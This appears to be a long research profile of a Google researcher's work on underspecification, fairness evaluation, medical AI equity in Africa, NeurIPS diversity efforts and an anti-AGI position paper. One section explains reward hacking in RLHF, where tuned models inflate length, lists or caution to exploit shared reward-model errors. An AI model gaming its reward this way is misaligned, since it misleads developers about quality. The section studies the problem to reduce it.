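- A contrastive test alters one detail of an input, such as the gender of a pronoun, and checks whether the prediction changes when it shouldn't.

Once developers can measure a requirement, they can train for it. In the ward example, one extra training case with readings of 2 and 0 and a true value of 2 would fix the weights at 1 and 0. But the developers would have to know that the second device would break, and the new model would be useless if the first device broke instead. D'Amour and Heller accepted that the requirements and the world keep changing, so the tests have to change too.

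### Reward models and reward hacking

Language models have a version of the same problem. Developers want a model to give answers that people prefer, but they can't ask people about every answer, so they use a reward model, which learns from a sample of human preferences to score another model's answers. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) tested what happens when a language model is tuned to such scores. Heller was one of 12 authors. The core contributors were Jacob Eisenstein, Chirag Nagpal, Alekh Agarwal and Jonathan Berant.

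Each example of human preference consists of a prompt x and two answers, one of which a person preferred. The reward model r learns scores that make these choices probable under the formula

p(y₂ preferred to y₁) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))))

If y₂ scores one point higher than y₁, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person will prefer it.

Developers can apply the scores in two ways. With "best-of-n", the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. With reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training changes the language model itself to maximise

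E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL

The first term is the expected score. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and λ sets the penalty for moving.

Both methods search for high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting errors in the measure instead of doing what it was meant to measure. The search also causes a distribution shift, because the high-scoring answers become less and less like the ones on which people gave their preferences.

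To see how much reward models agree, Eisenstein and colleagues trained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Versions of the same size differed only in the random seed for this first stage (pretraining), which determined their starting weights and the sample of text they learned from. The team then fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stay true to a document.

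The 25 models performed almost equally well on held-out data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy at judging Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining each selected the best of 16 summaries, their selections differed more than half the time. Some of these differences may be harmless, since two summaries can be equally good. The scores are stronger evidence of errors, because reward models with different pretraining scored the selected answer well below the score from the model that selected it. Models with the same pretraining as the selecting model scored the answer higher, which suggests that pretraining had given them some of the same errors.

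An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. The team tried the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalises disagreement. They first had to put the scores on a common scale, because the formula above depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. A reward model could add 100 to both scores without changing any preference, which would make the minimum or median across models meaningless. To prevent this, the team used a small extra term in training that kept the sum of each pair's scores near zero.

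The following invented scores show what an ensemble can and can't correct.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Off-topic | 2.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Padded with repetition | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Model 1 alone would select the off-topic answer. That answer's mean score is lower than the good answer's because the other two models don't make the same error. All three models overrate the padded answer, so it beats the good answer on the mean and on the other three measures.

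Reward models that differ in pretraining should share fewer errors, and ensembles of them did perform better. The team used a larger reward model to judge how often the selected Reddit summary beat one from the original language model. It won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the mean of five that differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% with the mean of five that differed in pretraining. Using one of the other measures instead of the mean made little difference.

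The judge had been trained on the same preference data as the smaller models and might have shared their errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the comparison using PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen those data, as the judge. Ensembles still beat single models. On the Reddit summaries, under best-of-64, ensembles whose members had different pretraining did significantly better than those whose members shared it. The two kinds of ensemble didn't differ significantly for the assistant under best-of-32.

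Best-of-n can't move far from the original language model, because its KL divergence from that model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.2 for 64 answers. RLHF moved much further, and in some runs the judge's scores fell even as the training objective improved. These drops were most common with single reward models and rarest with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining.

Even those ensembles failed when their reward models shared the same errors. In the assistant preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After RLHF with the ensemble, about half of the model's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. Training for factual accuracy instead produced shorter summaries with fewer numbers, and so fewer claims that could be wrong. The reward models had learned similar associations and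 extended them in the same direction to unfamiliar answers, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right. Thomas Coste and colleagues had argued the same year that ensembles were an effective remedy, but they used synthetic preference labels. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and reached a more negative conclusion.

The reward models in these experiments were small, and research has continued since. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports that researchers have reduced the computing resources ensembles need by giving one shared network several scoring outputs, or by fine-tuning only a small set of added weights for each member. Others average the weights of several reward models into one. These methods make ensembles more practical, but Eisenstein and colleagues noted that the more efficient versions they knew of varied only the fine-tuning, which leaves errors from pretraining in place.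 *UMM-RM* still lists systematic bias as a weakness of single reward models and proposes a different remedy, merging several specialised "experts" into one model.

### Disaggregated evaluation

Disaggregated evaluation, another name for the stratified stress test, means reporting a model's performance separately for each group of people. People often read a gap between groups as evidence that the model is unfair. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) showed that even the best possible model usually produces such gaps. Stephen Pfohl of Google Research led the paper, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference, and Heller and D'Amour were among its 15 authors.

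Suppose a model gives every patient a risk of either 80% or 20%, and these risks are exactly right in both group A and group B. Each group has 100 patients, of whom 50 in group A and 20 in group B have a risk of 80%. The hospital flags everyone at 80%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Cases among flagged patients | 40 | 16 |
| Cases among the others | 10 | 16 |
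| Sensitivity (share of cases caught) | 80% | 50% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

The model treats patients with the same risk identically, even though it seems to neglect group B. To raise sensitivity for group B to 80%, the hospital would have to flag about 48 of that group's low-risk patients, and roughly 38 of those would be false alarms. Group A patients with the same risk would go unflagged. Comparing only accuracy would show no gap between the groups.

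Pfohl and colleagues used causal graphs, diagrams that show which variables influence others, to work out when to expect a gap. They distinguished four simple situations. The last column applies to a model that isn't given each person's group.

| Situation | How the groups differ | What accounts for a gap in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | They have different features, but the same features carry the same risk | The features |
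| Outcome shift | The same features carry different risks because of something unmeasured | Neither features nor outcome alone |
| Label shift | The condition is more common in one group but looks the same in both | The outcome |
| Presentation shift | The condition is equally common but looks different | Neither features nor outcome alone |

The example above is a covariate shift. Under the other three kinds of shift, knowing a person's group generally improves the prediction, so a model that doesn't use it will be less accurate than it could be.

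The graphs also suggest a fairer comparison. The evaluator picks a variable V that might explain the gap, such as the patients' features, and reweights the whole population to match the group's distribution of V. The remaining difference is

T = (performance in the group) − (performance in the reweighted population)

In the example, the evaluator reweights the population to match group B's mix of 20% high-risk and 80% low-risk patients. The population's sensitivity then falls to 50%, the same as group B's, so T is zero and the mix of patients explains the entire gap. If T is clearly not zero, V doesn't fully explain the gap.

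Pfohl and colleagues confirmed the predictions on simulated data, then applied the method to US census data divided by race and ethnicity. They predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance. For income, the features explained much of the difference between groups, and adding race and ethnicity to the model helped only a little. For insurance, adding them improved predictions for nearly every group, and the features generally didn't explain the differences. The true causes behind census data are unknown, so these results can count against a proposed explanation but can't establish the right one.

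A zero difference doesn't prove the model is good, either. Under covariate shift, even a badly trained model gives people with the same features the same score if it ignores group membership, so it can pass the reweighted test. Its errors may still fall mainly on a group that was scarce in the training data. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommended using the method alongside ordinary disaggregated evaluation.

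People missing from the data are harder to deal with. In a group of 100 people with identical features, 50 might be ill. If half of the ill people never reach the clinic that collects the data, the data contain 25 ill people and 50 healthy ones. A model that fits these data perfectly gives a risk of 33% when the true risk is 50%, and no test on the same data can reveal the error. The evaluator needs outside knowledge of who is missing and why.

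The analysis also assumes that accurate predictions benefit each group, but whether they do depends on how people use them. Pfohl and colleagues wrote that fairness is about how an intervention based on the model affects people's outcomes, and that even an accurate model can worsen disparities.

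## Health equity studies, conference roles and public positions

The notice for Heller's September 2025 talk at the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Center mentions her interest in "the inclusion of all people" in developing AI, medical or otherwise. In her research, she has pursued this mainly by co-authoring studies of which people medical AI serves badly and what people outside the usual test populations want from it. Her Google colleagues Stephen Pfohl and Mercy Asiedu, among others, led these studies.

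### Finding equity harms in medical answers

Disaggregated evaluation is simplest when each prediction is either right or wrong. A language model's answer to a medical question can run to several paragraphs and be accurate but still repeat a stereotype. In *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find such faults and tried it on Med-PaLM 2, a Google medical model from 2023. Heller was one of 30 authors.

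The team consulted nine US experts on equity, held focus groups with physicians and studied Med-PaLM 2's failures. They settled on six kinds of bias:

- The answer is wrong for some people, such as one on joint health that says young people are not at risk.
- It leaves some people out. An answer about incontinence might cover only women who have given birth.
- It uses a stereotype.
- It omits causes outside a person's control, for example by noting that a group gets late cancer diagnoses without mentioning poor access to care.
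- It accepts a biased premise in the question.
- It could deprive some people of information or care, for example by giving one group worse advice about malaria.

Raters looked for these biases by judging single answers, comparing two answers to the same question, and comparing answers to two questions that differed only in a detail such as the patient's race or location. The third method is a contrastive stress test, except that a person has to decide whether the answer should have changed.

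The questions came mainly from EquityMedQA, a collection of seven datasets that the team designed to provoke biased answers.

| Dataset | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| OMAQ | 182 | Questions by human writers, many with a biased premise |
| EHAI | 300 | Questions about health disparities in the US |
| FBRT-Manual | 150 | Questions by human writers, based on Med-PaLM 2's failures |
| FBRT-LLM | 3,558 | Questions by a language model, based on the same kind of failures |
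| TRINDS | 106 | Questions about tropical and infectious diseases |
| CC-Manual | 123 pairs | Paired questions by human writers |
| CC-LLM | 200 pairs | Paired questions by a language model |

A language model wrote about four-fifths of the questions in the collection, and these generally exposed less bias than the ones written by people. The raters saw answers to only 661 of the 3,558 questions in the largest dataset.

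Physicians, health equity experts and members of the public gave 17,099 ratings. The equity experts found bias in 12.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers to EquityMedQA, compared with 3.0% of its answers to ordinary health questions. The difference shows that EquityMedQA's questions draw out biased answers, as the team intended. Because the questions are deliberately provocative, the higher figure doesn't estimate how often a patient would have received a biased answer. On the ordinary questions, the equity experts judged Med-PaLM 2 less biased than its predecessor, Med-PaLM, in 19.3% of comparisons, more biased in 2.0%, and no different in the rest.

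The results also depended on who rated the answers. On a mixed set of 240 questions, the equity experts reported bias in 22.0% of answers and the physicians in 7.8%. Members of the public reported bias more often than either group. Pfohl and colleagues suggested that physicians may look for biological explanations while equity experts look for social ones, but they had no correct answers to check the ratings against.

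The errors were known, however, for nine questions from an earlier study of false beliefs about race. Med-PaLM 2 repeated the misconception that Black and white patients differ in skin thickness, and only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged it. The method catches this error if a single vote is enough to mark an answer as biased, but not if a majority is required. Most raters also did not flag answers that recommended race-adjusted kidney-function formulas, although newer guidance has dropped the adjustment. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure may miss some bias.

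The ratings may also overcount bias, since raters judged only bias and could have marked down answers that were poor in other ways. The team tested just two models, both now superseded, so the percentages are of historical interest. Other researchers can still use the questions and rating forms with newer models, although the forms can't show whether a biased answer would harm anyone's health.

### Surveys and interviews in Africa

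Pfohl and colleagues called for similar work outside Western countries. By then, Asiedu had led two studies of attitudes to medical AI in Africa, and Heller co-authored both. The first, *The Case for Globalizing Fairness* (2024), surveyed 625 people in five countries and consulted 28 experts. According to the abstract on Heller's Google Research profile, about 40% of the people surveyed associated AI with an undercurrent of colonialism. The experts generally doubted that technology developed solely by former colonial powers would benefit Africans.

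For the second, larger study, *Nteasee* ("to understand" in Akan Twi), Asiedu, Haykel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 50 experts from 17 countries for 90 to 120 minutes each. The experts, chosen from 445 volunteers, included doctors, public health researchers and machine-learning specialists. The researchers separately surveyed 672 members of the public online in November 2023: 169 in Nigeria, 128 in South Africa, and 125 each in Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda.

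The public was optimistic. About three-quarters said they would probably trust a health intervention that used AI, and 98% saw some benefit for their country. But 47% were at least moderately concerned about AI in health, and 66% thought it would empower rich countries at Africa's expense. Only a third would definitely use a tool that was less accurate for some group of people.

The experts also saw opportunities, such as sparing health workers repetitive administration, but they spoke far more about mistrust. They traced it to colonial history, marginalisation and a lack of transparency, and they wanted local communities involved from the start. Before the interviews, the team asked the clinicians about an imaginary foreign diagnostic tool with three weaknesses. Nine said they would worry most about its poorer performance for African Americans, whom most of them considered similar to their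 own patients. Four chose its need for past health records, which are often on paper. The clinicians worried least about its training on images from a different device. They may have underestimated this problem, since copies of Google's retina model performed differently from one another on an unfamiliar camera.

The experts and the public differed partly because they answered different questions. The experts rated whether characteristics such as language and literacy would make a tool work differently for groups within Africa, and 71% thought all the listed characteristics probably would. The public rated how well a tool would work for them personally, and most expected no difference. Both can be right, because the public survey included only people with at least a high-school education, very good English and some familiarity with AI. Nearly a third of these respondents expected their literacy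 to make a tool work better.

The survey included a randomised experiment in which half the respondents read about a data-collection project by an international organisation called HealthMax, and the other half read about the same project by a local one, HealthMax Afrique. Serious privacy concerns were less common with the local name (46%, compared with 56%). Ratings for exploitation and colonialism didn't differ significantly.

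Asiedu and colleagues acknowledged that their findings may not extend to people who have less education or speak less English, the same people the experts expected AI to serve worst. Google funded the study, and all the authors were current or former Google employees.

### AfriMed-QA

Asiedu was also a senior author, and Heller again a co-author, of *AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024), a test of medical knowledge that draws on African sources. It contains 15,275 questions in English from 621 contributors in 16 countries. About 4,000 are multiple-choice exam questions, about 1,200 ask for a short written answer, and 10,000 are questions a patient might ask.

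The team tested 30 language models. On the experts' multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o did best with 79%, while the smallest model, Google's Gemma-2B, scored 17%, no better than guessing. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters mostly scored between 40% and 60%. These scores matter for clinics that lack reliable internet and need a model small enough to run on their own machines. Models with medical training did worse than general ones of similar size. All 30 models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have overtaken them.

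The main result was that GPT-4o scored 8.9 percentage points lower on AfriMed-QA's African exam questions than on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.6 points lower. Olatunji and colleagues suggested that the models had learned mostly from Western data. Diseases, available drugs and the age for a vaccine can vary by region, so whether an answer is good can depend on where the patient lives.

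There are other possible explanations. The American questions had been public for years, and some models may have seen them in training. The African questions may also have been harder. Models did relatively well on questions that mentioned African places, which came mostly from trainees, and worse on the professors' questions. A fairer test would compare questions of equal difficulty that differ only in the local knowledge they require.

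In blind comparisons, members of the public rated the models' answers to patients' questions above clinicians' answers, which were shorter and left more out. The public judged relevance, helpfulness and local fit, but not correctness. Clinicians who checked the content found that smaller models made more errors and more potentially harmful statements. The dataset is also limited, with more than 60% of the experts' multiple-choice questions coming from West Africa and no images or African languages.

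A related project, TRINDs, tested language models on 52 tropical and infectious diseases. The models did best when the question included the patient's location and background as well as the symptoms, according to the abstract on Heller's profile.

### NeurIPS and ICML

Heller's conference work began at a difficult time for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Fortune reported that at the 2017 meeting a well-known researcher joked publicly about sexual assault, and that allegations of sexual misconduct against two other researchers followed. When the organisers surveyed attendees, many reported harassment and said the conference tolerated a sexist atmosphere.

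NeurIPS created the role of diversity and inclusion chair in 2018 and gave it jointly to Heller and Hal Daumé III, a researcher at the University of Maryland and Microsoft. The conference's *Diversity & Inclusion* page lists Shakir Mohamed, who had worked with Heller at Cambridge, as one of their four advisers. Heller and Daumé kept the role in 2019.

Packt Hub described their talk at the 2018 meeting, which they began by acknowledging that, as a white man and a white woman, they did not represent the range of experience in the room. They listed the steps taken that year: a survey of demographics and inclusion, a stricter code of conduct, and up to $100 a day for childcare, with support from Google and DeepMind. Organisers also sent invitation letters early to help with visas and began to consider visa processing when choosing future locations. The chairs held a town hall and wrote NeurIPS's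 *ML Ally Pledge* (2018), in which they asked attendees to condemn harassment and act against it every day of the conference.

At the same time, researchers were arguing about the conference's old acronym, NIPS, which invited sexual jokes. Staff and students at Johns Hopkins University had asked for a new name in March 2018, according to Synced (2018). The board polled past attendees and received 2,270 replies, about 86% of them from men. Packt Hub reported that around 30% supported a change and 31% strongly opposed one. Among women, 44% supported a change and 25% strongly opposed one. In October the board kept the name, saying the poll had produced neither a consensus nor a popular alternative.

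More than 1,200 people had signed a petition against that decision by the time The Register (2018) covered it. Critics objected that the board had surveyed only past attendees, which left out anyone the name had kept away. The board's president, Terrence Sejnowski, replied that the board had made every effort to keep the survey open and fair. The name was the board's choice rather than the diversity chairs', and in November the board reversed its decision and adopted NeurIPS.

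Fortune reported that many women found the 2018 meeting more welcoming, though it gave no figures. The new name, the code of conduct and the chairs' other measures were all introduced in the same year, so no one can tell which of them helped.

In 2019, after the psychologist Celeste Kidd used a keynote talk to discuss sexual harassment, Heller told Fortune that "diversity and inclusion ensures that the field of AI benefits society" and praised Kidd's advocacy. AIhub's *NeurIPS continues to grow in size and diversity initiatives* (2019) quotes her hope that the conference would become "a role model for others".

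In 2024 she was a programme chair of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), held in Vienna that July. Programme chairs oversee the review of submitted papers and make the final decisions on which to accept. *Behind the scenes at #ICML2024* (Smith, 2024) lists a video interview with Heller from the first day, part of Amin Karbasi's series on how the conference makes its decisions.

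### The argument against AGI as a goal

The following year, ICML published *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), a position paper Heller wrote with 15 co-authors. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches human abilities across a wide range of tasks, and many researchers treat it as the field's ultimate aim. Heller and her co-authors argued that the field should have many specific goals instead.

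Their first premise is that people use "AGI" to mean different things, and that the shared word hides their disagreement. OpenAI's public definition refers to systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to press reports cited in the paper, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft set the threshold at $100 billion in profits. Choosing between these definitions means deciding what AI is for, which is partly a political and ethical question.

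The second premise is that vague goals lead to bad science. If no one has said what would count as failure, researchers can present almost any improvement on a benchmark as progress. The paper calls this vagueness about goals "underspecification", though Heller's work with D'Amour used the term for training procedures that leave a model's behaviour open.

Generality creates a similar problem. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues listed eight meanings of the word in machine learning, from handling many tasks to handling unfamiliar data. They argued that developers who promise a general tool can put off deciding what it should do and for whom. This makes testing harder, because a system for every purpose has no defined list of conditions to test. The Duke team could count Sepsis Watch's false alarms because the system had one task, known users and a definition of sepsis.

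The last part of the argument is that a single goal directs money and computing resources towards the few companies that can pursue it, and leaves other disciplines and most of the public with little say. The goal can also be the wrong one. The authors pointed out that the field neglected deep learning, the basis of today's language models, for decades while industry invested heavily in hand-written expert systems.

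They recommended that the field state its goals precisely, pursue many of them, and involve more people in choosing them. If researchers still want one overall aim, they proposed supporting and benefiting human beings, which is at least as open to interpretation as AGI. They partly answered that objection by calling for democratic processes to settle what counts as a benefit, but such processes would not give researchers a goal as precise as the first recommendation requires.

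Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discussed the best reply to their argument, which is that the field needs a better definition of AGI rather than a different goal. They acknowledged that the levels of AGI proposed by Meredith Morris and colleagues, modelled on those for self-driving cars, avoid some of the problems, and that others might do better. But they argued that AGI appeals to people because it offers one unifying vision, which conflicts with pursuing many goals, and that the term is now too hyped for a careful definition to fix.

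Attempts to define AGI have continued. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) had 33 authors, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, one of its best-known critics. Their agreement on a text weakens the claim that the term is hopelessly contested. But *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), which calls AGI an established and rigorous field, sets a different standard, that AGI must adapt at least as generally as a human scientist. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human ability as the measure. Like the position paper, it calls for a clear goal and a way to measure progress, but it proposes another single goal in place of AGI.

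A precise definition of AGI would answer much of the complaint about bad science, but not the objection to having only one goal. That objection depends on whether pursuing AGI crowds out better work, and the evidence that it does is thin. The authors acknowledged that chasing benchmark scores and excluding outsiders are problems throughout AI research. They argued that talk of AGI makes both worse, but they didn't compare research that pursues AGI with research that doesn't.

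The paper doesn't show which of its arguments Heller contributed or how strongly she holds each one. Three of her co-authors, Eryk Salvaggio, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and Margaret Mitchell, presented it on the Tech Policy Press podcast *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Her own talk that September is better evidence of her view. According to its abstract, the talk would give "reasons to value specificity in AI research", particularly in health. This matches the paper's first recommendation, although the abstract didn't mention AGI. Her examples included collecting data suited to different parts of the world and using wearable sensors to predict mood disorders in maternal health.
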